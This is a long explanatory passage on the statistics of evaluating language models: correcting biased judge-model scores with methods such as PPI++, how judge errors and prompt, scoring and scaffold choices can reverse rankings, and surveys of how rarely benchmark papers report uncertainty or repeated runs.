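Suppose the shop has people label 50 good answers and 50 bad ones. The three terms in the brackets are then 0.00091, 0.00013 and 0.00115. Dividing their sum by 0.7² gives a variance of 0.0045 and a standard error of 6.7 points, so the 95% interval is about ±13 points, more than twice as wide as the one the tool would print. Over half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the sensitivity.

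Lee and colleagues suggest labeling unequal numbers of good and bad answers to narrow the interval. For the shop, their rule gives about 69 good and 31 bad, but this reduces the margin only from 13.1 points to 12.4. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of replies, the margin would be about 10 points, because the 100 human labels would still leave that much uncertainty.

### Is the judge worth correcting?

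If humans have to label 100 answers anyway, the shop could use their grades as the score, which would be more precise in this example.

| What the shop does | Estimate and 95% margin |
| --- | --- |
| 200 judge verdicts, no correction | 76% ± 6, but around the wrong value |
| 200 judge verdicts, corrected with 50 good and 50 bad labeled answers | 80% ± 13 |
| Unlimited judge verdicts, corrected with the same labels | 80% ± 10 |
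| Humans grade 100 random replies, no judge | 80% ± 8 |
| Humans grade 100 random replies, the judge grades those and 200 more, combined with PPI++ | 80% ± 7 |

PPI++, in the last row, is a version of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the average human grade and adjusts it according to whether the judge scored the unlabeled replies higher or lower than the labeled ones. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less informative, so a bad judge does little harm to the estimate.

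Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge with unlimited verdicts beats human grading with the same number of labels. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right at least 85% of the time in the most favorable case, where half of all answers are good. For a chatbot like the shop's, with 80% good answers, the judge has to be right about 89% of the time.

They then tested seven real judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two replies is better. None passed, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini passed. Whether a judge passes depends as much on the task as on the judge, and the strongest models of late 2026 may pass more often.

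A big advantage of the older Rogan-Gladen correction is that its labels can be reused. PPI++ needs human grades for a random sample of the current version's replies, so every new version needs new labels. Rogan-Gladen needs only the judge's error rates, so it still works when the share of good answers changes, and the shop could even build its labeled set from old failures. This depends on the judge having the same error rates on the new version's good and bad answers as it had on the old ones.

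Human labels also have errors. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that rating criteria often have more than one valid interpretation. When they do, a judge that disagrees with the human label isn't necessarily wrong.

### Showing that a product is good enough

Sometimes a team only needs to show that the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into one on the judge's rejection rate, then lowers that second limit to allow for uncertainty about both the verdicts and the judge's accuracy.

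Suppose the shop will release its chatbot only if it can show, with a 5% risk of error, that fewer than 25% of replies are bad. The shop's judge would reject 27.5% of replies from a chatbot exactly at that limit, but it rejects 24% from the real chatbot, which gives bad replies 20% of the time. If the shop had 10,000 verdicts and knew the judge's accuracy exactly, it could pass any chatbot with a rejection rate below 26.8%, including this one. If it instead estimated the judge's accuracy from 50 good and 50 bad answers, the cutoff would drop to 21.7%, and the same chatbot would fail.

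Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap". No practical method closed it in their simulations or in tests on three collections of toxic or unsafe text. Their test was better than human grading alone when the judge was good, but versions of prediction-powered inference were usually better than both. The main advantage of their method is that it shows the team how accurate the judge is.

The method is designed to keep the risk of passing a bad system at the chosen level of 5%. But the error terms in the underlying theorem shrink only with the square root of the number of labels, so the 5% is approximate with a few dozen labels. Feng and colleagues warn against picking the best of several judges using the same labels that later calibrate it.

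### How a comparison can reverse

A judge model will still rank two systems correctly on average if it makes the same mistakes on both, but it can rank the worse one higher if its mistakes differ between them.

Suppose the shop moves its chatbot to a new model, and the share of good answers rises from 80% to 84%. The team uses Inspect and never named a judge, so the new model also grades the answers. If the new model is a stricter judge that accepts only 80% of good answers and still rejects 80% of bad ones, the score will fall by almost 6 points, from 76% to about 70%, even though the share of good answers rose by 4 points.

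Correcting both scores with the old judge's error rates makes this worse. The new version's corrected score is 72%, an apparent loss of 8 points. Using the same correction for both systems divides the gap between their scores by J, here 0.7, which widens the gap but can't change which system scores higher.

Naming one judge for both versions removes this problem, but a single judge can still be harder on one system's style than on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and two larger models each judged whether their reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing the final answer. Fiedler used the benchmark's answer key as ground truth and set aside a third of the questions for calibration.

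| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Both corrected with Qwen's labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Each corrected with its own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

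Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's, and the other judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed nearly the same pattern. The raw verdicts therefore wrongly put Qwen ahead, with intervals for the difference that excluded zero. Using Qwen's labels to correct both models' scores made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B. Correcting each model's score with its own labels removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ put Gemma ahead, and it overstated the lead. All the estimates came from one random split of the questions, so the overstatement may be due to an unlucky draw of the third used for calibration.

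Consistent verdicts from a judge model did not prevent errors in the score. Gemma 4 31B was so stable in early tests that Fiedler ran it only once per response, but its raw result was about as wrong as that of Mistral Large, which Fiedler ran five times per response.

This was a difficult task for a judge. The judges graded the reasoning, while the answer key checked only the final letter, so rejecting a right answer for thin reasoning could count as a judge error. That may explain some of Gemma's low acceptance rate. A judge given a reference answer, like the shop's, should do better.

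Fiedler proposes that teams report J for each system, and the difference between the two, before they trust a shared correction. This would have given a clear warning in biology, where Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. It would not have done so in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The true gap between the models there was only 0.3 points, but the raw verdicts put Gemma about 4 points behind, and the shared correction put it 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero in every case. The roughly 430 calibration questions were too few to detect a difference in J that was large enough to matter.

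A judge model can also get the gap between two models right while getting both scores wrong. On law questions, Mistral Large scored the two models at 72% and 70%, when their true scores were 33% and 31%. The gap was almost exactly right because the two errors happened to cancel.

### A release check that ignored its judge

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, comparing the product's automatic checks with a careful human review of simulated conversations. Unlike the shop's judge, which affects the score, this product's judge produced findings that had no effect on whether a test passed.

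In one batch, the checks caught two of the nine recurring problems that the reviewers found. In another batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the checks flagged nothing.

The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of those 125 failed. The pass/fail check never used the judge's scores, and a conversation failed only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, so 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the cart were misfiled under brand voice.

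Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often noticed the defects, but their evidence is incomplete because they sorted the judge's notes by keyword and didn't check how many were correct. When two people independently reviewed a sample of 80 conversations from the project, one flagged 15 and the other nine. The judge wrote notes on more than half of its conversations. Many of those notes may therefore have been false alarms, and a check that failed every conversation with a note might have been unusable.

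The correction formula also fails when a check reports no failures. If a check catches 20% of defective conversations and never raises a false alarm, a reported defect rate of 10% implies a true rate of 50%. But a reported rate of zero gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is, and only human review can show that defects exist.

Many of the missed defects involved several turns of a conversation, such as an agent losing track of which order the customer was confirming. Inspect's default judge could easily miss these too, because it receives only the original question and the final answer unless the user includes the full history.

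### Agreement among judges

People often suggest using several judges to make grades more reliable. Inspect lets a user name several judge models and counts a grade only if more than half of them return it. Promptfoo can require two out of three judges to pass a reply, which triples the grading cost. Its example uses three OpenAI models, which may well share some biases, and promptfoo suggests swapping in another company's model for more variety.

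Inspect can also measure how much the judges agree, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the judges agree no more than they would by chance. Suppose two judges both pass 70 of the shop's 100 replies, both fail 14, and disagree on the other 16. They agree on 84%, but two judges that pass most replies will often agree by chance. If they assigned the same numbers of passes and fails at random, they would disagree on about 34% of replies. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.34, or about 0.54.

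The measure is off by default, even when the user names several judges. The UK AI Security Institute explains that Inspect normally merges the judges' grades into one, which discards the individual grades needed to calculate alpha. The user has to combine the judges with `multi_scorer()`, choose the `collect` option to keep every grade, and add `krippendorff_alpha()` to the metrics. By default, alpha treats grades as unordered categories and counts any two different grades as a full disagreement. This suits pass/fail grades, but for ratings from 1 to 5 the user should choose the ordinal setting, which counts a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

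Low agreement is a useful warning, because if two judges disagree about a reply, at least one of them is wrong or the rubric is unclear. High agreement is much weaker evidence that the judges are right. In Fiedler's biology test, both judges accepted 75% of Gemma's correct responses and at least 97% of Qwen's, and both preferred the wrong model. Agreement with a human grader is better evidence of accuracy than agreement between models.

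### When raw verdicts are good enough

A team looking for bugs can use a judge to pick out conversations worth reading from far more traffic than people could review. The team doesn't need an unbiased pass rate for this. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time. Missed failures matter more, so the team should also read some conversations that the judge passed.

Raw verdicts can also roughly rank systems. If the judge's error rates are the same for every system, raw scores put the systems in the right order on average, and a shared correction wouldn't change that order. Equal error rates are most plausible for two versions of one product with a small difference, such as a corrected fact in the instructions. They are least plausible when the versions differ in length, tone or underlying model because, according to promptfoo, judges tend to favor longer answers, confident answers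 and answers from their own model family. In tests on Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues found that raw verdicts sometimes ranked models in the wrong order and that correction helped.

Judge error is less likely to hide a large gap than a small one. For a true gain of 30 points to look like a loss, the shop's judge would have to go from accepting 90% of good answers to accepting less than about 60%. A gain of 4 points disappears if the acceptance rate for good answers falls by about 3 points.

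Zhang and colleagues recommend treating automatic judges as a "regression floor", a cheap check that runs all the time and catches known problems when they return. The shop could run its judge every night, have someone read the newly failed conversations each morning, and have humans grade a random sample whenever it wants to publish a number.

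## How far do default prompts and scoring rules move the result?

Changing the prompt format or the scoring rule can raise or lower a model's score on the same questions by tens of points. The reported error bar doesn't include this variation because it is calculated from a single configuration.

Suppose the shop is choosing a model for its next chatbot and gives each candidate 100 multiple-choice questions about retail rules. One candidate scores 80%, with a printed standard error of 4 points. If the model's scores under other reasonable formats have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error for a claim about the model in general is

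SE(total) = √( SE(printed)² + SD(formats)² )

which is 5 points. With 10,000 questions the printed error would shrink to 0.4 points, but the total would stay at about 3.

When the shop tests its finished chatbot, the prompt is part of the product, so other prompts don't matter. The scoring rule still does.

### What the tool decides

A test question might ask "How long do customers have to return a coat?" and offer 14, 30, 60 and 90 days as options. A template turns this into a prompt, labels the options with letters or digits, and may tell the model to reply with the label only. The tool can also put solved example questions, often three or five, before the test question. Models trained as assistants are trained with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and the tool can add these markers or send plain text. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), a paper on a Portuguese leaderboard,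 explains that in LM Evaluation Harness, a configuration file for each task sets the template and how the tool extracts an answer from the output.

The tool can then search the model's written reply for an answer, for example for a single letter from A to D, or compare the probabilities of the listed options, as LM Evaluation Harness does on many multiple-choice benchmarks. One version of probability scoring gives each option the score

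(1/L) × Σ log P(next token of the option | question and earlier tokens)

where L is the option's length in tokens, and picks the option with the highest score. A model can't lose marks here for phrasing its answer badly. But a wrong option can win because it is a common phrase, a problem that Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, describes.

### A dollar sign and a hidden setting

LM Evaluation Harness grades each response to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, under two answer-extraction rules, a strict one that requires an exact format and a more flexible one. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, ran Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on 1,000 of the problems. The same responses scored 23.2% under the strict rule and 56.6% under the flexible one. The model tended to write "$18" where the strict rule required "18".

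The 95% intervals for these scores are about 21% to 26% and 54% to 60%. Each interval is reasonable for its own scoring rule. The strict score is relevant if another program will read the output and fail on a dollar sign, and the flexible score is relevant for judging the model's arithmetic. More than four in ten of the responses that the strict rule marked wrong had the right answer, so anyone who read ten of them would almost certainly have noticed.

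Singh also found that in version 0.4.12, the tool automatically turns on `fewshot_as_multiturn` when the user turns on chat formatting. This setting presents each solved example as a separate exchange in the conversation. The table shows how this and other changes affected the same model on 200 GSM8K problems. The baseline used chat formatting, the flexible rule, and three examples in a single message.

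| Change from the starting point | Score | Problems whose grade changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | — |
| Examples as separate exchanges | 51.5% | 48 |
| Chat formatting off | 47.5% | 64 |
| All of the tool's defaults (chat formatting off, five examples) | 49.5% | 60 |
| Strict extraction rule | 12.0% | 91 |

When the examples were formatted as separate exchanges, 30 problems went from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time, so the 6-point drop might not carry over to other problems. Still, a setting the user never touched changed nearly a quarter of the grades, while compressing the model to save memory changed an average of 29%.

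Turning off chat formatting lowered the model's GSM8K score by 10 points but raised its score on 400 MMLU questions by 4.5 points, so neither setting was better overall. These results come from one small model, and larger models may follow the expected format more reliably.

### One benchmark name, three packages

Even teams that report their settings can get very different scores from different tools. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B through three tools with the same nominal settings: temperature zero, no solved examples, 300 questions and the same random seed. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and BBQ tests for social bias.

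| Package | TruthfulQA | BBQ | What it compares on TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LM Evaluation Harness | 46.0% | Not included | The probabilities of the full answers |
| HELM | 61.7% | 91.0% | The probabilities of texts that join question and answer |
| Inspect | 67.7% | 68.3% | The probabilities of the letters A to D |

The packages' scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. Li and colleagues stress that the packages score different things under the same benchmark name, so the gaps don't show that any package is wrong. The prompts and chat formatting also differed, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Each package drew its own 300 questions, but that would typically change the difference by only 3 or 4 points. The experiment used package versions from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may be different now.

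Li and colleagues conclude that disclosing a configuration isn't enough to reproduce a score in another package. A reader would also need the package's name and version, and preferably the exact prompts.

### Three models in 612 tests

The main experiment in *SafetyRepro* varied the settings within a single evaluation program. Li and colleagues tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) on five benchmarks, using 292 to 295 questions from each. They combined four prompt templates, three sampling settings, three numbers of solved examples (none, three or five) and two scoring methods. After excluding combinations that make no sense, such as random sampling with probability scoring, they had 48 configurations for each of four benchmarks and 12 for the fifth, or 612 results across the three models. Where sampling was random, they averaged five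 runs.

The reversal rate for a pair of models is the share of all configurations that put the model that wins less often ahead. It is zero if one model never loses and 50% if the configurations split evenly.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Reversal rate of the least stable pair | Orderings of the three models that occurred, out of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | Misconceptions | 48% | 5 |
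| BBQ | Social bias | 44% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 35% | 5 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 29% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 25% | 3 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could have produced any ranking of the three models by choosing among these settings. When Li and colleagues dropped the two settings with the weakest basis in existing benchmarks and tools, five of the six rankings were still possible on XSTest, but the reversals on CrowS-Pairs disappeared.

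The reversal rate probably overstates the problem somewhat, because it counts a one-question lead the same as a 20-point lead. But the scores also moved a lot. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 14% to 69%, and changing only the scoring method could move it by 47 points.

A smaller test with larger Qwen and Yi models compared four configurations, including both scoring methods. The gap between the best and worst configurations shrank to less than 7 points on ToxiGen and XSTest, but on TruthfulQA it was still 63 points for Qwen and 28 for Yi. Larger models may therefore be less sensitive to configuration on some benchmarks, while their scores still depend heavily on the scoring method on others.

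The study's own software had the same kind of problem. An audit of the code found eight faults, including one that cut off long prompts, and fixing them moved one of the 612 scores by 51 points.

### Rankings under 26 configurations

Parupudi tested more models on more questions, using 12 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and 3,679 questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks. The study combined four ways of writing the prompt with six orders of the answer options, which gave 24 configurations, and added two more that used probability scoring. Every model ran at temperature zero.

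Gemma 4 31B came first under the reference configuration with 88%, but its scores ranged from 31% to 89%. It won in 16 of the 26 configurations and Qwen3 14B won in eight, usually by about 100 questions or more. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B won once each, by one and three questions respectively, so those wins mean little. Still, Mixtral moved a long way, from eleventh under the reference configuration to a near-tie for first under probability scoring.

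Labeling the options with digits instead of letters changed the winner from Gemma to Qwen under all six option orders. Parupudi also measured accuracy when an answer had to be correct under every variant of one setting. On average, the answers to 60% of questions stayed correct across option orders, 40% across prompt formats, and 31% across scoring methods. Varying the scoring method reduced accuracy the most, even though it had the fewest variants.

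Some of this drop probably comes from the tool failing to read answers correctly. The tool allowed only eight tokens per reply and marked any reply without a recognizable label as wrong. It also converted replies to capitals before looking for a standalone letter from A to D, so it could mistake the word "a" for option A. The highest score by any model was 63% with digit labels and 88% with plain letters. Parupudi leaves separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work.

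### How much of the problem is bad grading?

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 76 points between equivalent prompt formats. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that rigid grading exaggerates such differences.

Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the small model Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, depending on the template. When the models wrote their answers and a judge model graded them, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's scores across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The average correlation between the rankings of the four open-weight models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a rule-based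 grader that recognized equivalent expressions was as stable as the judge.

This is good evidence that much of the instability comes from scoring. But on ARC-Challenge the models also went from having their options ranked to writing answers, so the comparison changed two things at once. The judge also didn't stabilize every ranking, since on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. When people graded a sample of answers from all six benchmarks, they found that for 27% of questions at least one template changed whether the answer was correct.

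A judge model also has its own prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four models under five wordings of the judge's instructions. Between wordings, 43% of the models' rank positions changed on SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, while none changed on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

Stronger models seem less sensitive to prompt wording. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 gave nearly the same predictions under every version of the prompt, while weaker open models often changed theirs. A stronger model's score can still be wrong if the extraction rule misreads a correct answer.

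### When a shared default is good enough

People usually defend defaults by saying that even an arbitrary configuration makes scores comparable if everyone uses it. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* gives this as a reason to share task files. A default chosen in advance also stops developers from picking whichever configuration makes their model look best, as they could on XSTest.

Whether the defense works depends on how a score breaks down:

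score = overall average + model effect + configuration effect + interaction

The configuration effect raises or lowers every model's score equally, so it cancels when a team subtracts one model's score from another's. The interaction helps some models more than others, and it doesn't cancel. For example, a strict extraction rule that lowers every model's score by 10 points doesn't change the ranking, but if the rule rejects answers with dollar signs and only one model writes them, that model can drop in the ranking.

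The interaction can be large enough to reverse a clear lead, as five pairs of neighbors in Parupudi's reference ranking show:

| Higher-ranked model | Lower-ranked model | Lead, in points | Configurations that reversed the order, out of 26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3 14B | 0.1 | 21 |
| Qwen3 4B | Gemma 4 E4B | 4.8 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.3 70B | 4.8 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 4B | 5.2 | 1 |
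| Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.2 | 0 |

Qwen3 4B's lead over Gemma 4 E4B in the reference configuration is more than six standard errors by Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, which leaves no reasonable doubt about the lead in that configuration. Yet almost half of the configurations reversed it. The two Qwen3 models had a similar gap but changed order in only one configuration. One pair is weak evidence, but models trained in similar ways could well react similarly to formats. If so, a shared default works best for comparing versions of one model or product, which is what most product teams do.

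Other results are also mixed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its own scores for three models with HELM's and found that the models' order often stayed the same even when the scores differed. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) ranked seven models on questions about images under 48 neutral prompt formats. The ranks varied substantially overall but much less on one of the five datasets. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the best template for one model was also best for another on only about 30% of datasets, so any shared template will favor some models.

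For agents, the scaffold is part of the configuration. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept a fixed scaffold as one valid way to compare models, but only for claims about that scaffold. They cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other under one standard scaffold. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to the Claude Code scaffold raised its score by 9.5 points.

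In their own experiment, they ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Every model gained at least 8.5 points from the full scaffold, while models using the same scaffold were never more than 5 points apart. Zhang and colleagues also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, which is much weaker evidence. Six is the maximum possible with three models and three scaffolds, but it would occur about 47% of the time if the models were equally good and their order in each scaffold were random.

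### Sampling configurations instead

A team that wants to make a claim about a model in general can treat the configuration like the questions, as something to sample. Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error and a confidence level. They suggest being within 1 point of the true average with 90% probability.
2. Define the set of prompts that mean the same thing, for example by varying the wording, the order and labels of the options, and the solved examples.
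3. Run a cheap model on many random prompts, such as 100, and find the smallest number of prompts whose average is reliably within the chosen error of the average over all of them.
4. Run every model on that number of random prompts and report the distribution of scores.

If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the number of prompts needed is about (1.645 × standard deviation / acceptable error)². For an acceptable error of 1 point, a standard deviation of 3 points across prompts requires about 24 prompts, while a standard deviation of 1 point requires three. Lior and colleagues found that the number varied by model and by benchmark. On the benchmarks they tried, the number needed for the small Llama 3.1 8B was a safe estimate of the number needed for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

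They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three benchmarks. The models' score ranges often overlapped, but this doesn't justify their conclusion that there was often no definitive winner. If two models both do badly on the same prompts, one can score higher on nearly every prompt even though their ranges overlap, so it would be better to compare the models prompt by prompt. Some of the spread also came from sources other than the prompts. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, each new prompt came with a new sample of questions, and GPT-4o ran at temperature 1.

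The method is affordable for short answers. Running all three benchmarks cost $60 to $100 for each of four models, and $420 for Llama 3.3 70B. For agents, running every task in 24 configurations would often be too expensive. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing at least two models in two scaffolds, which can at least reveal a large interaction between model and scaffold. A team with a small budget can also assign each question a random prompt from the set and use the same assignments for every model, which needs no extra runs.

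Sampling only makes sense among configurations that measure the same thing. Averaging the strict and flexible GSM8K scores would give Singh's model about 40%, which measures neither its arithmetic nor its formatting. The team has to decide which of the two it wants to measure and fix the extraction rule to match before it varies the wording, the option order and the examples.

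## How do researchers and product teams test in practice?

Most published benchmark papers compare models without any measure of uncertainty, and the developers of about two thirds of code benchmarks didn't repeat their experiments. Product teams mostly rely on people reading outputs. The evidence about researchers is stronger, because anyone can check their papers and count how many follow these practices. The evidence about product teams comes only from surveys and interviews, which have small samples and few questions about statistics.

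### Error bars in benchmark papers

The broadest review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), covered 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% of them, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The review started from 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out off-topic papers, which left 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. One expert then answered a list of questions about each paper, including an open question about the statistical methods it used to aggregate and compare results. A second reviewer sorted the open answers into categories, and the first checked the sorting.

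Two experts reviewed each paper in a random sample of 46. Their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 across the categorical questions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reviewer could also easily overlook an error bar in an appendix, so the 16% figure for papers with a measure of uncertainty may be a few points too low. Even if the reviewers missed as many of these papers as they found, about two thirds of all papers would still have none.

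The count stops in 2024, the year Miller's guide to error bars came out, so practice may have improved since. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Most of these researchers could have added a standard error in minutes. According to Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching, which marks each answer right or wrong, for at least some of their scoring. The simple formula for the standard error of such scores requires only the score and the number of items. But the formula treats the items as a random sample, and only 17.1% of the benchmarks selected any of their items at random.

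Some researchers leave out error bars because they think producing them takes too many resources. *AgentArk* (2026), a paper on training one agent to do the work of several, gives the compute needed for repeated experiments as its reason. Even Bean and colleagues use confidence intervals as an example of a recommendation that may take too many resources to follow. Researchers do have to retrain a model to measure how much its results vary between training runs. But they can calculate a standard error across test items from the grades of a single run, which they already have.

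### Repeated experiments

Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 672 benchmarks for programming tasks from 2014 to 2025 and found that the papers for 33.4% of them reported a repeated experiment. Researchers who repeated an experiment without saying so were counted as not having repeated it. Two annotators labeled each paper independently, and their agreement ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across the review's questions. The total includes 87 benchmarks that nobody had run on a language model. Without those, the share could be as high as 38%.

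The review also gives a figure of 30.5%, which is easy to misread. It is the number of unrepeated benchmarks from 2025 (205) divided by all 672 benchmarks since 2014. Within 2025, the unrepeated share was 65%. The yearly counts give a clearer picture:

| Year | New code benchmarks | With a repeated experiment | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 to 2023 | 146 | about 34 | 23% |
| 2024 | 210 | 79 | 38% |
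| 2025 | 316 | 111 | 35% |

Repeated testing became more common after 2023 and then leveled off. Cao and colleagues emphasize that the number of benchmarks without repeated tests keeps rising, but the increase between 2024 and 2025 was mostly because researchers published 50% more benchmarks.

Ignorance only partly explains why researchers don't repeat experiments. Cao and colleagues also surveyed 49 researchers, 21 of whom had built code benchmarks. Some knew that repeating experiments was important but hadn't done it, for lack of time or other practical reasons.

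Readers often can't repeat the experiment either. Only about half of the code benchmarks disclose settings such as the temperature, and 38% don't release their prompts.

More recently, Anand (2026) audited 628 papers for *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks scored by judge models. Human coders found that only 16.7% stated whether the evaluation ran more than once, while two language models that coded the papers independently found 20.0%. These figures include papers that reported a single run, so the share that repeated their evaluations is probably lower.

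Between 46% and 67% of the papers reported uncertainty. The older review's figure was 16%, but the difference doesn't prove that practice has improved. Anand counted any report of uncertainty, while Bean and colleagues asked how papers compared their results, and the two samples cover different kinds of paper. A narrower review, *Typed Decision Models* (2026), found confidence intervals or significance tests for the main results in 15 of 27 papers on one type of model. Bjarnason and colleagues say that most papers on agents report a single run per task, but they don't give a count.

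Researchers who do repeat their evaluations can still end up with copies of earlier responses. Anand had judge models grade each reply three times, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were identical, character for character. The service that passed requests to the models was reusing stored responses. Anand noticed only because the records included an identifier for each response, and would otherwise have concluded that judge models are perfectly consistent.

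### Claims smaller than the noise

A missing error bar does little harm if the gap between two systems is large, but many published gaps are small. Anand estimated how large the gap between two systems' scores must be to exceed the noise on four sets of questions. With one judge and the usual number of questions, this threshold ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The median of 60 published improvements was 0.28 points. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench were below that benchmark's threshold.

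These thresholds are strict because they allow for a different judge ranking the two systems differently, and because one of the study's nine judges was deliberately weak, which makes disagreement look more common than it would be among good judges. A researcher who claims only that one named judge prefers the new system needs a smaller gap. Most researchers want to claim that the new system is better, though, and that claim depends on the choice of judge.

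Differences in configuration add to the problem when researchers copy competitors' scores from other papers. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports released with open-weight models and found that only eight included reruns of the competing models under one setup. Different tools can give the same model scores more than 20 points apart on a benchmark with the same name, so a 2-point lead over a copied score means very little. Language models coded the reports in this study too, and a program checked that each passage they quoted appeared in the report, but not that they had interpreted it correctly.

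In at least seven of the papers covered by *Typed Decision Models*, the researchers also chose a design, metric or threshold after seeing evaluation results. One series of changes to a model's input raised its correlation on a video-quality test from 0.576 to 0.797. Such changes may be real improvements, but scores on the data that guided them tend to be too high.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a mistake that looks like careful work. Researchers have a judge model grade everything and people grade a small part of it. They report that the two sets of grades agree well, then run a significance test on the judge's grades as if people had given them. Arawjo cites 11 published papers as examples.

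In Arawjo's simulations, good agreement offered little protection against false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, they were most common when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because, when a judge makes little random error, its remaining bias toward one system stands out. In one demonstration, the researchers did nearly everything right. They combined several judges, held back data for validation and had two people grade a random subset, but the test still produced a highly significant false positive.

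Few researchers seem to know about the available corrections. A search of the main computer-science library for "prediction-powered inference" returned only ten results, and people Arawjo spoke to in several fields had not heard of it.

### How product teams check their products

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of deployed AI agents. The survey received 306 responses between July and October 2025, and the paper analyzes the 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot phase. It also draws on interviews with 20 development teams.

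Among these systems, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used a judge model and 42% used fixed rules. But every question was optional, and only 31 people answered this one, 23 of whom reported human checks. Even if the 31 respondents were a random sample of all teams with deployed agents, the 95% Wilson intervals would run from 57% to 86% for human checks and from 35% to 68% for judge models.

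Because respondents could pick several methods, these figures don't show which one a team trusts most. About 39% used both a judge and human checks, so roughly three in four teams that used a judge also had people check outputs.

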